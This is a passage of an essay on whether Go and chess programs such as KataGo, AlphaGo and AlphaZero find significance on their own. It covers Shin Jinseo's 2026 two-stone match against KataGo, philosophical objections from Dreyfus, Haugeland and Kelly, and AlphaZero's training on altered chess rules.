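If openings have converged, that confirms the ideas spread but weakens the case that each player found them convincing. Someone may copy a sequence because everybody else does, or because the program rates it highly, without knowing why it works. A forum post that quotes the feature, towforce (2026), in *Article*, includes the observation that even top players do not understand all of AI's moves. Lee Sedol, now retired, objects to the copying itself: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

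If professionals all converge on KataGo's moves, any error it makes can become part of human precedent, and few players will have a reason to look for it. When professionals followed different teachers, one school could expose another's mistakes.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo chose the two-stone handicap for his match against KataGo in July 2026. He placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point as compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Morse values this head start at about 18 points. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, KataGo estimated at the start of the third game that Shin led by 18.5 points and had a 99% chance of winning.

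The time limits also favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo, which ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking.

| Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
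| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

In the first game, KataGo's second stone (move 3) approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that it had wiped out all his preparation and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart (羊城晚报). He played cautiously and his lead slowly shrank. A slight mistake at move 90 then forced him to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and he failed. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) treats the result as another failure to get past the wall that Lee had met ten years earlier.

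Two days later Shin chose the "flying dagger", a long and very complicated joseki that fills a large part of the board, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing, but he found the right reply. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

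In the deciding game, Shin built territory and avoided large fights. He attacked once, at move 80, and used the strength he gained at the top and in the centre to make points.

### What the match shows about the gap

Shin told the Busan Ilbo newspaper that an even game against AI is still too difficult, and that a human could barely hold out even at his best. But he had gained confidence that people can narrow the gap.

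Some commentators estimated the gap between Shin and KataGo from the scores. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* subtracts Shin's winning margins from his head start of 18 points, which suggests that KataGo outplayed him by about 13.5 points in the second game and about seven in the third. Morse makes a similar calculation for the third game. Seven points is roughly the advantage of moving first, so Shin might have held KataGo close to level with only the first move as a handicap. Morse calls this conclusion absurd and does not believe it.

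He is probably right. Shin started with a large lead, so he could avoid fights and accept small losses in return for safety. In an even game, quiet play that cost him seven points would lose.

Other two-stone games are a better comparison. FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at this handicap, by Morse's estimate. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time, so his result suggests that his chances were better. But the casual games allow one minute per move, and Shin had five hours. Morse also says that the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's handicap settings, which make it play more aggressively when it is behind. The sponsors are considering stronger settings for next year.

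Observers disagree about what the remaining gap between humans and programs consists of. 羊城晚报 emphasises fighting. Once a program starts a fight or ignores a weak group, the opponent can be almost sure that it has an answer ready, so a human does best to avoid fighting. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but lacked its ability to judge the positions at the end of a calculation. Shin might see two very different continuations, one leaving him nine points ahead and the other eight, without being able to tell which was which.

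If Morse is right, people still trail the machine mainly in judging what matters in a position, and much less in working out sequences. His view fits AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions per second. But his view is one teacher's reading of three games, and Shin's decision to avoid fights is some evidence against it.

### What a player trained with engines has absorbed

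Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI and is nicknamed "Shintelligence". His moves match the AI's suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

Comparing how often different players' moves match a program's is informative, but a player's match rate is weak evidence of how much he or she has learned from programs. Shin and colleagues found that professionals matched KataGo about 40% of the time across 71 years, in games that mostly predate strong programs. AlphaGo Zero's network agreed with professionals on about half their moves, though neither had learned from the other. The rate depends on the program, the stage of the game and what counts as a match, and it includes obvious moves that any strong player would make.

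Morse says that in the second game KataGo steered into the flying dagger's complications as if a human would find them hard. But Shin had studied the sequence with KataGo and memorised the answers, so he played it perfectly, which helped him beat the program. KataGo does not take into account that an opponent may have prepared a line.

Shin's plan for the last two games was his own and differed from what KataGo would have done, but it relied on an engine's sequence and on years of training in how an engine evaluates a position. He had learned enough from KataGo to know which of its moves he could not follow up as well as it could. This reliance complicates the popular account of the match. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin in its headline as saying that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI. According to Live in the Future, he also said that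 copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses.

Shin makes a similar distinction in his autobiography. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes a passage in which he describes true AI study as working out moves beyond the program's recommendations, in search of "an answer beyond the answer".

Lee Sedol said the difference in strength between himself and Shin was like that between heaven and earth, the Korean daily Financial News reported in September 2026. His assessment is generous, and he is the only person to have beaten AlphaGo in an official even game. The match cannot confirm it, because nobody in 2016 played today's KataGo with two stones, and the AlphaGo that Lee played was a much weaker program.

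### The argument from adoption

People who think the machines are original can argue that the programs found things that matter in Go, since professionals have adopted them. This is a good argument because Kim Jiseok and Shin Jinseo cannot search tens of thousands of positions before each move. If an idea still works for them, its value must lie in the position rather than in AlphaGo's or KataGo's computing power. A person can then learn to see it, as the grandmasters apparently did to some extent with AlphaZero's chess puzzles.

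The ideas that players adopt are a biased measure of how much the machines have found. Players take up ideas that are easy to carry out, such as the shortened 3-3 invasion, but avoid a correct sacrifice that needs 40 accurate moves afterwards. Counting adopted ideas therefore misses discoveries that only a program can use, and it includes some moves that players copied because they were fashionable. The quality of human play rose after 2016, so fashion is unlikely to explain the whole change, though the rise was measured using KataGo.

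The argument fails when someone uses it to show that the ideas mattered to the program. Kim had a tournament game to win. Shin was playing for prize money and a car, after a defeat that had embarrassed him in public. Both had these goals before they opened a Go program, and a better corner sequence mattered to them because it served those goals. AlphaGo's training had raised the value of the same sequence before any professional tried it, and Kim's win changed nothing in the program. Whether anything was at stake for AlphaGo depends on facts about AlphaGo, which a record of what people did with its moves does not contain.

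## The objection that the rules supply the significance

Kim Jiseok and Shin Jinseo wanted to win, and AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, but people had decided long before what counts as a win. Critics of the machines' achievements build an argument on this fact:

1. The win condition settles what counts as good play.
2. A program's discoveries are good only by that standard.
3. People supplied the standard.
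4. Most of life has no standard of this kind.
5. So success at games is little evidence that a machine could find what is relevant in the rest of life.

The objection combines two arguments. One is that if people supplied the standard for judging a program's moves, the moves get their significance only from people. The other is that games differ from the rest of life, and this difference doesn't depend on who supplied the standard. Even if the rules of Go had been found carved on a meteorite, a strong Go program would still be weak evidence about how to raise a child. The philosophers who defend parts of the objection also disagree about what makes games special.

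### Where Dreyfus put chess and Go

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early critic of AI. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) divides intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Role of meaning and situation | Example games | Suitable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | None | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Look-up or trial and error |
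| II. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and the same in every situation | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Complete calculation |
| III. Complex formal | The situation inside the game matters, but nothing outside it | Chess, Go | Search that skips unpromising options |
| IV. Nonformal | Both matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Riddles | None |

In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends only on the rest of the board. Dreyfus accepted that programs could make some progress at these games, but he expected them to get stuck because people play using abilities from the nonformal area.

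Dreyfus's example is a chess player thinking aloud while choosing a move. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended before calculating how a pawn push and a queen check might win it. Dreyfus asks how the player noticed the rook. Checking every enemy piece and all its possible defenders would use up too many of the hundred or so positions that a person examines. By comparison, MacHack, a chess program of the time, once considered 26,000 alternatives in 15 minutes for a single move. Dreyfus argues that the player "zeroed in" on the rook because cues from all over the board, most of them at the edge of awareness, made that area look promising.

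AlphaZero's search of thousands of positions per second looks even less human by this measure. But AlphaGo Zero's network could play strongly without any search, because it takes the full board as input and rates every move in one pass. Dreyfus thought chess programs lacked a counterpart to the master's sense of promising and threatening areas, and this is close to one. He doubted that a digital computer could do this, because it has to apply definite rules to definite data, but he was wrong, at least about Go.

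However, Dreyfus's doubts were about programs that are given adult skill from the start. He left open whether a computer could begin like a child and learn, and he called the limits of chess programs an empirical question. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus can therefore concede chess and Go and still defend his view of nonformal activity, which he considered different in kind from these games.

Dreyfus later tied relevance in chess to the player's involvement. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) describes how novices trade pieces whenever the point count favours them. Competent players set goals, so when they are attacking the king on one side of the board, they see that losing material on the other is irrelevant. They also take responsibility for the result, which brings hope, risk and threat. AlphaZero similarly learned when material matters less, from only a score at the end of each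 game, so although people may acquire this judgement through involvement, that isn't the only way to acquire it.

### When nobody has listed the options

Dreyfus argues that outside games, even simple objects have no fixed relevance. Whether and how a knife matters depends on whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. A program could look for clues to the setting, but it would need to identify the wider setting to determine which clues count, and so on without end. He thinks people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation organised by their needs and purposes. A programmer could not list all those needs, because they are indefinite until people try to satisfy them and because cultures revise them.

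Another philosopher, John Haugeland, gives an example from 1960 in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006). A translator who reads "The box was in the pen" has to decide whether "pen" means a fountain pen or a playpen. A typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen, so it must mean a playpen. A program might store the sizes of all three objects and still fail to identify size as the relevant fact. If the previous sentence was about missing microfilm, the box may be small enough to fit in a fountain pen. Haugeland says that AI researchers struggled with this problem for a generation, with dismal results.

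Today's language models resolve such sentences easily, and they can translate and answer riddles, which Dreyfus thought no program could do. But because they learned from vast amounts of human writing, they are weak evidence about whether a machine can find what is relevant without human precedent.

Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance. In their view, an algorithm works in a small world, a frame with definite inputs, operations and goals that a programmer has provided, directly or indirectly. A living thing is in a large world and has to make its own frame by turning a vague predicament into a definite problem. They take the contrast between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

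They give several reasons why no algorithm could do this completely. The features that might matter in a real situation do not form a definite set, so nobody can list them in advance. The features that matter in different situations share no property that a program could look for. And a program that searches for the right frame needs a set of candidate frames, but that set is itself a frame that somebody must have chosen.

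In Go, people settle what can matter before the first move. The programmer encodes the board, the legal moves and the rule for deciding the winner, and nothing off the board can affect the result. But a player must still work out which of the many possible moves and positions are important. Savage himself thought that playing even a game of chess by considering every possible course in advance was utterly beyond human power.

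The claim that algorithms never face the problem of relevance also depends on defining relevance by a living thing's own goals. Under that definition, a program without its own goals doesn't have the problem, however well it plays. But if "relevant" means only "bearing on what should be done", AlphaGo faced the problem at every move. For example, a stone that breaks a ladder affects which move is best, whether the player is a person or a program.

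Living things would also face the regress of frames if choosing a frame always required first choosing another. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by grounding relevance in how living bodies are organised, which no organism chose. But training might stop the regress for a machine in the same way. They answer that even a system that learns without labelled examples works within a frame set by its programmers. This is true of AlphaZero, but their argument works only if it is true of every possible learning machine.

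### Commitment to the rules

Haugeland's own argument is about the standards that make a game the game it is. Henry Jackman sets it out in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical paper on Haugeland's book *Having Thought*. Chess players need everyday skills, such as recognising a rook or seeing that a king is in check. They must also be able to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules.

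Suppose a player finds that her opponent's only bishop, which has always stood on white squares, is now on a black one. No legal move could have put it there. If she plays on, and would do so whatever happened, nothing on the board can count as a mistake. In Haugeland's view, the piece is a bishop and not just carved wood because players committed to chess insist on finding out what went wrong in such cases, and give up the game if they cannot put it right.

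In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland distinguishes meaning that something has in its own right from meaning that people confer on it. He ties the first kind to responsibility. A person can refuse to follow a rule, for example out of love or conscience, but a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. A committed scientist will also face the possibility that a whole theory must be abandoned.

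AlphaZero shows no such commitment. A simulator computes every position, so a bishop never ends up on a square of the wrong colour, and the program never has to insist that the rules be followed. By Haugeland's reasoning, its moves are chess moves because people are committed to chess.

Jackman objects that on Haugeland's account such standards can never turn out to be false. If everything we call a cat proved to be a robot, we would say that we had been wrong about cats, but Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any. Jackman allows that the account may suit chess, where the standards are conventions. If he is right, games are even less like the rest of the world, because people do discover that their idea of what makes something a cat or a lily was mistaken, while nobody can discover that bishops really move like rooks. Chess has no standards that could turn out to be mistaken,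 so AlphaZero could not have shown an ability to correct them.

More recently, *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applied his ideas to large language models, arguing that nothing can understand language without care and the capacity to take responsibility, or what Haugeland called "giving a damn". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Giving a Damn* describes a broader version of the view, in which things make sense to us only in light of commitments we have made. In this form, the objection is hard to test by performance because it concerns whether a machine cares rather than what it can find. Even a model that translated every sentence perfectly would not understand if it lacked care.

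### Changing what counts as good

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly contrasts Go with fields whose standards can change. MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) opens with a 1913 concert in Vienna, conducted by Arnold Schoenberg, that ended in a riot. Schoenberg's compositions gave up conventional tonality and treated all 12 notes as equals. Kelly considers this creative in the fullest sense because Schoenberg changed what people understand music to be.

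Kelly grants that AlphaGo is creative "in some important sense". But he calls Go a toy domain because the nature of goodness in it is "simply not up for grabs": a strategy is good if and only if it wins. Engineering lies somewhere between Go and music. Anyone can see whether a bridge falls down, but such tests apply only once people have specified the problem well. Kelly allows that a machine that solved a famous problem in mathematics might count as a creative mathematician, but he would still compare it to AlphaGo and not to Schoenberg. AI systems have since solved such problems.

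What makes a Go move good is a little less simple than Kelly suggests. Lee's move 78 won him the fourth game, yet most professionals now think it should not have worked. Players judge a move by how it would fare against the best replies, which a single result does not reveal. This standard is still fixed, as Kelly needs it to be.

Players also have standards that are more specific than the win condition but more general than a judgment about a single move. They had learned, for example, that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much territory. AlphaGo led professionals to accept revisions to some of these standards. Kelly himself says that an innovation counts as creative only if some community comes to accept it.

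In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, describes a style of thinking as a conceptual space whose structure allows some ideas and excludes others. She distinguishes exploring the space, by finding new ideas within it, from transforming it, by changing its structure so that previously impossible ideas become possible. She uses Schoenberg as an example of transformation.

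Move 37 was exploration relative to the rules, which had always allowed a stone on that point. It departed from the players' sense of which moves were worth considering, and Zhou Ruiyang's remark that no move is impossible any more suggests that AlphaGo helped to transform that sense. But the transformation happened in the players. AlphaGo Zero never learned the maxims, so it had no such limits to go beyond. The earlier AlphaGo was limited by the low prior probabilities it had learned from human games to give some moves, but its search overrode them.

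Neither program changed the win condition or the rules. People occasionally do, as when they allowed a pawn to move two squares on its first move. In *Individuating games*, Ridge (2020) presents this change as a puzzle, because chess seems to have remained the same game despite the new rule. Anyone who wants to improve chess must judge it by a standard outside the game, such as whether it is interesting to play, and AlphaZero had no such standard. But most great players never reform their game either, so fundamental creativity, in Kelly's sense, separates Schoenberg from Lee Sedol as well as from AlphaGo.

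### What the win condition leaves open

The most direct reply to the critics is that the win condition does not show a player which features of a position matter. Go has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. The rules determine who wins each of them, and so in principle the best move in every position. Arithmetic likewise determines the prime factors of a 300-digit number, but the credit for finding them still goes to the person who does so.

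Human players had essentially the same win condition for centuries. Under it, some fifth-line shoulder hits and early 3-3 invasions were good moves even while teachers warned students against them. The rules made these moves significant, but players did not learn of that significance from the rules.

A critic can answer that human players lacked only practice. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, and scoring each one by the rules took very little computation. The critic may say that with a fixed standard and that many trials, finding good moves is just a matter of searching.

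The program had to learn more than this objection implies. Most positions were new, so it could not look up what had worked before, and nobody had specified which features of those positions would predict the winner.

But the critic is right that the learning required a standard that could be applied easily and many times. A doctor who wonders whether a faint rash matters cannot treat the same patient millions of times and count the recoveries. The reply shows that a machine can find unlisted features when someone supplies a standard and an easy way to apply it, but it leaves open what a machine could do without an easy test.

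Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, reaches a similarly mixed verdict in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards comparative psychologists apply to animals. One sign of insight is mental scenario building, in which an animal tries out actions in its head before it acts. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of this, but that AlphaGo cannot use its skill in other domains. AlphaGo's scenarios are also more reliable than an animal's, because its simulator always computes the correct next position, whereas an ape that imagines using a stick may be wrong about how the stick will behave.

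### Goals that players choose

People gave AlphaGo the goal of winning at Go, but Lee Sedol did not invent that goal either. If moves have only borrowed significance whenever someone else devised the goal, then Lee's moves had only borrowed significance too.

Critics can answer that human players adopt the goal for themselves. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Anyone can arrange chess pieces into a checkmate in a few seconds. A chess player accepts rules that forbid this because she wants the activity the rules make possible. C. Thi Nguyen adds in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that many players temporarily adopt the aim of winning because they enjoy the struggle, not because they value victory for its own sake.

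AlphaZero gives up no easier method by following the rules, because its simulator offers only legal moves. By Suits's definition, it therefore does not play chess.

Daniel Dennett rejects that kind of conclusion in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). He asks what would count as really playing chess if what the machines do does not. He argues that Kasparov's brain is, as far as anyone knows, also a search engine that avoids wasting time on unlikely branches. Deep Blue relied on its designers' analysis, but Kasparov also drew on hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess, passed down through players, coaches and books. AlphaZero has since strengthened this point because it used none of that work.

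Dennett concedes that computers, unlike people, don't know when to accept a draw, because they can't be bored or embarrassed. A person who agrees to a draw or resigns may be thinking that life is short and other things matter more than chess. A programmer can only imitate this with an arbitrary rule. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had such a rule and resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%, whereas Lee, when he retired in 2019, was deciding what to do with his life.

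It therefore matters little that someone else supplied the goal. Lee differs from AlphaGo in that he had his own reasons for adopting the goal and could give it up. This is a difference in caring about the goal, and it does not determine who finds the better move.

### Goals that come from evolution

Human goals outside games also have sources that nobody chose. Natural selection gave people hunger, fear and a liking for company, and their families and cultures added much more. If significance is borrowed whenever a goal comes from outside, then all human significance is borrowed.

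Jaeger and colleagues answer that a goal belongs to a living thing because it helps keep that living thing going. Each process in a cell depends on other processes there and helps produce others. A cell that fails to take in food soon stops being a cell, so food is good for the cell itself, whatever evolutionary history made it seek food. What matters in the surroundings also depends on the kind of body. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill its way through, while a porpoise needs a streamlined shape.

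AlphaGo is not precarious in this way. The contest between successive networks in AlphaGo Zero's training resembles natural selection, but the networks did nothing to maintain or repair themselves. DeepMind's engineers and a supply of electricity kept them running.

This answer explains how a goal can come from evolution and still be an organism's own, but it is less clear how much of human caring it explains. Jaeger and colleagues say that self-maintenance provides only a lower bound for what is good for an organism. Lee did not need a beautiful game of Go to stay alive, and people sometimes die for the things they care about. An account that starts from a cell's need for food has to explain how such concerns develop and why they could not develop in any other way.

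Even if only precarious beings can care, other systems may still be able to identify what is relevant to a goal. Jaeger and colleagues write that a being that wants nothing cannot realise what is relevant "for you". AlphaZero may have nothing that is relevant for it, but it can still pick out what is relevant to winning a game of chess.

### Whether reward could be enough

A more ambitious reply is that games are not so different from the rest of life. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their examples include a squirrel seeking food and a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Each would need perception, memory and planning to do well, although the reward specifies none of them. *Reward Is Enough* cites AlphaZero as a case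 where this happened. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate abilities, but AlphaZero learned them all from a single number at the end of each game.

If the proposal is right, the ability to find what is relevant can develop through the pursuit of reward, like other abilities. The robot's reward might be simple, but nobody could list everything that affects it. A wet towel, a broken jar or a guest who arrives early could matter. A robot that learned to handle such a kitchen from its reward alone would be strong evidence against a sharp line between small and large worlds. AlphaZero does not provide that evidence, because everything that affects its reward is on the board.

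Someone also has to choose the reward. A robot that scores points for a clear floor may throw away a child's half-finished jigsaw. Whoever defined the reward should have seen that the jigsaw matters, which is itself a judgement about relevance. Under the proposal, the machine finds what serves the reward, but people still have to decide what the reward should include.

Silver and Sutton partly address this objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own long-running experience, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user wants help getting fit, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and change the combination if the user is unhappy with the results.

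With such a method, the system could work towards a standard as it goes, so nobody has to fix the whole standard in advance. This weakens the premise that life differs from games because it has no such standard. But the user's satisfaction now takes the place of Go's win condition, so the significance still comes from outside the system. The user may also be satisfied with something that is bad for her, whereas a program that meets the win condition in Go has won.

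### Novelty in the eyes of an observer

Kelly and Dreyfus both value the ability to go on changing without a fixed end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to define this ability exactly. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

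novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnable: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E means the average. Suppose the artifacts are successive versions of a Go program. After studying the first ten, an observer mispredicts 40% of version 20's moves and 55% of version 30's. The later version is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the observer studies five more versions and the error for version 20 falls to 30%, the program is also learnable so far.

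A television showing random noise fails the test because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about the noise, and then nothing new follows. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels remains surprising, but the earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. Its successive versions surprised experts, who could learn from them and were then surprised again. The researchers also call AlphaGo narrow. The rules of Go limit the search enough to make it practical, and the researchers think people find the results novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game".

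The AlphaGo example fits the definition only loosely. Novelty requires that something less predictable always follows, but a program's improvement at one game eventually slows. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended over a limited period, and AlphaGo probably meets this weaker standard at most. They also cite Shin and colleagues to claim that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it, but that study did not include games against AlphaGo.

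Part of the objection is already built into the definition, because the observer decides how to measure prediction errors. Hughes and colleagues say that this choice represents what the observer finds interesting. They give human observers a special place because they want systems that are useful and safe for people, but they also allow other observers, including a superhuman AI that judges its own output. Such a system could be open-ended by its own measure even after people could no longer follow it. Prediction errors would not show whether the system cared about what it found.

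### Which premises survive

The critics are right that the win condition determines what counts as good play and that people supplied it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are therefore not evidence that a machine can work out which goals are worth pursuing. But human players also received the goal from other people, so the goal's human origin does not make human discoveries more original than the machines'.

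Admittedly, a program's discoveries are good only by the standard of winning. This does not show that people supplied the discoveries, since they had that standard for centuries and overlooked some of what it implied. Go and chess still differ from problems where nobody can list the options or score millions of attempts. The difference is one of degree, because many problems outside games have a partial test of success. A record in Go reveals less about problems whose tests are less complete.

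The critics are probably also right that AlphaGo did not care about winning, but this point does not depend on who supplied the goal. Lee cared about a goal that other people had invented, and a machine that invented its own goal could still have nothing to lose.

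## Tests that change the rules, the goal or the opponent

If the rules supply the significance, as the objection holds, then a feature of a position matters only because it helps to meet the win condition. Changing the win condition should therefore change which features matter, and a program's old judgements should become unreliable until it learns new ones. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by altering the rules of chess and by training opponents to beat one particular Go program. Go programs with slightly different goals provide a further comparison.

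Altered games that almost nobody has played seriously have another advantage as evidence. There is hardly any human precedent for them, so a program's judgements about them can't be a rediscovery of what players already knew.

### Nine altered versions of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including Kramnik, trained AlphaZero on nine versions of chess, each with one main rule change but the usual board, pieces and starting position. For each version they trained a new network from random settings for a million steps, then had it play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move.

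Two of the changes concern castling, a move that takes the king towards a corner and brings out a rook in the same turn. Another concerns stalemate, normally a draw, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

| Version | Change | Knight | Rook | Queen | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 88.2% | 97.9% |
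| No-castling | No castling at all | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 87.8% | 98.1% |
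| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step back | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from their third row | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 | 81.0% | 96.4% |
| Torpedo | Pawns may always move two squares | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 71.9% | 89.4% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 88.2% | 98.0% |

The piece values are measured in pawns, so a lower value for the rook can mean that pawns have become stronger. As in the study of AlphaZero's concepts, the researchers fitted weights to the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece, but here the weights predict the results of the one-second games instead of the network's estimates. For classical chess this gives roughly the values that beginners learn, so the method seems sound.

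Stalemate=win is the only version that changes the win condition, and it changed play surprisingly little. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports 2.4% fewer draws than in classical chess at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Some endings that are draws in classical chess become wins, including king and two knights against a lone king, where stalemate can be forced, and some endings with king and pawn against king. But AlphaZero could usually avoid these endings or defend in another way.

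Changing how pawns move had a much larger effect, even though the win condition was still checkmate, because a new pawn move affects plans in nearly every position, while stalemate affects only a few endings. The importance of a feature therefore depends on what the rules allow during play as well as on how the game is won. A critic can accept this, because people write both kinds of rules.

However, the people who chose the new rules did not know all their consequences. Kramnik, a former world champion, was right that No-castling would give White a slightly larger advantage. But he had also expected Stalemate=win to produce more decisive games and more wins for White, and the results of AlphaZero's games surprised him.

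### Pawn-sideways chess worked through

In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns keep their normal moves and can also step one square left or right. The draw rate is the same as in classical chess, but the piece values are the furthest from the classical ones.

In classical chess, a knight is worth an estimated 3.05 pawns, so giving one up for two pawns loses about one pawn in value. In Pawn-sideways chess, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns, so the same exchange gains slightly. AlphaZero often made such exchanges in this version, which is evidence that its own choices had changed too. The estimated values alone show only what tended to win, and do not directly show what the network responded to.

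Pawns gain value partly because they can repair their formation. In classical chess, a pawn with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files may remain weak for the rest of the game, and players make long plans to attack it. If the pawn can move sideways to rejoin the others, the weakness may disappear before the opponent can attack it. Kramnik concluded that permanent pawn weaknesses cannot exist in this version. About 11% of moves in the one-second games were sideways pawn moves.

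The change also affects openings. In the Chigorin Defence, Black brings out a knight on the second move instead of supporting a central pawn. From this position, the classical version of AlphaZero won 197 of 1,000 games as White and lost 21, while the Pawn-sideways version won 720 and lost 7. Tomašev and colleagues found no quick tactical reason for the difference. White seems to gain a lasting advantage that AlphaZero gradually turns into a win.

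McGourty (2020), in *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, describes an endgame Kramnik used as an example. White has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen, but a black rook is stopping it. In classical chess White is completely lost. But if pawns can move sideways, the pawn moves to c7, the rook follows it to the c-file, and the pawn moves to d7. Black can no longer stop it from becoming a queen, and White wins. A player relying on classical experience would have given up on a winning position.

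Kramnik called this version the most "alien". Even after studying AlphaZero's games, he found the principles of play "somewhat mysterious", Doggers reports in *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*.

### What has to be relearned

Tomašev and colleagues also compared the openings that the networks favor. Before any search, the Pawn one square network gives 60% of its probability to four first moves that each advance a pawn one square, while the classical network gives them 13%. A search guided by the classical network would therefore spend much of its early effort on other moves.

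*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* takes opening sequences from a network trained on classical chess and calculates how probable they are under networks trained on other rules. Its figures imply that a typical classical opening is about 13 times less probable under the network trained with stalemate as a win than under the classical network, and roughly 30 billion times less probable under the one trained with pawns that can move sideways. Some of the second difference arises because pawns have more legal moves. The first may have nothing to do with the rules, since AlphaZero networks trained on the same rules have disagreed strongly about the Berlin defence. Comparing two classical networks would show how much difference to expect by chance.

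Every network in the study was trained from scratch, so the results do not show how badly a classical network would play under the new rules. Some of its ability should carry over at once. If a programmer gave the classical AlphaZero the Stalemate=win rule, its search would score a stalemate correctly as soon as it reached one. But until further training corrected the network, it would still rate many of the affected endings as draws and guide the search towards moves that suited the old rule.

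People carry over old judgements as well. In January 2020, professionals played a blitz tournament of No-castling chess in Chennai, and 89% of the games were decisive. They could play sensibly from the start because most of their chess knowledge still applied. In one game, Arjun Kalyan faced D. Gukesh, who later became world champion, and developed a knight to f3 on his fourth move. This is a natural move in classical chess, but without castling the king needs another route to safety, and AlphaZero preferred to leave f3 free for a pawn that could help shelter the king.

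### Winning, and winning by more

A program's goal can also change while the rules stay the same. AlphaGo played to win regardless of the margin of victory, as its move 167 against Lee showed. KataGo's goal combines the expected margin with the chance of winning. 羊城晚报 overstates this by calling KataGo a perfectionist that seeks the largest margin.

The two goals can favour different moves. In a hypothetical position, a program is ahead near the end of a game, but one of its groups is slightly weak. It can add a stone to protect the group, or take a lot of territory elsewhere and risk losing the group.

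| Move | Likely result | Other result | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the group | Wins by 6 | Loses by 2 | 99% | 5.92 points |
| Take territory | Wins by 14 | Loses by 30 | 96% | 12.24 points |

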